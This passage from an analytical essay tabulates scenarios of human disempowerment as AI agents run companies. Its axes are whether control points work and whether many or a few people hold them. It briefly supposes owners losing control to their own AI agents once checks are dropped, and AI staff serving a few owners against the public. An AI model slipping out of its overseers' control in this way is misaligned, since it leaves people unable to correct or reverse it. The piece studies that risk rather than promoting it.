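Whether people could change their minds depends on two things: whether the control points in companies work, and how many people hold them.

| Control points | Who holds them | Who is disempowered | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Many shareholders and voters | Nobody completely, though workers can no longer strike and people without shares depend on their votes | Yes, through elections, shareholder votes and courts, as long as those still function |
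| Work | A few hundred people | Almost everyone else, although humans still decide the future | Only if the few agree or a government can still force them, because their AI staff would obey them and not the public |
| Fail | Many people, on paper | Everyone, including owners who may be getting richer and not notice | Perhaps early on, since many people have the right to act and some might notice, but hardly once everyone depends on the companies |
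| Fail | A few hundred people, on paper | Everyone, including the few | Probably the hardest case, since few people could notice the failure and the rest would have no right to act |

A society could also move from one row to another. A few hundred owners who competed fiercely might drop their checks one by one and lose control to their own agents. A government could try to prevent this by breaking up their holdings and spreading the shares among the public, but that would bring back the problems of scattered owners and stronger competition.
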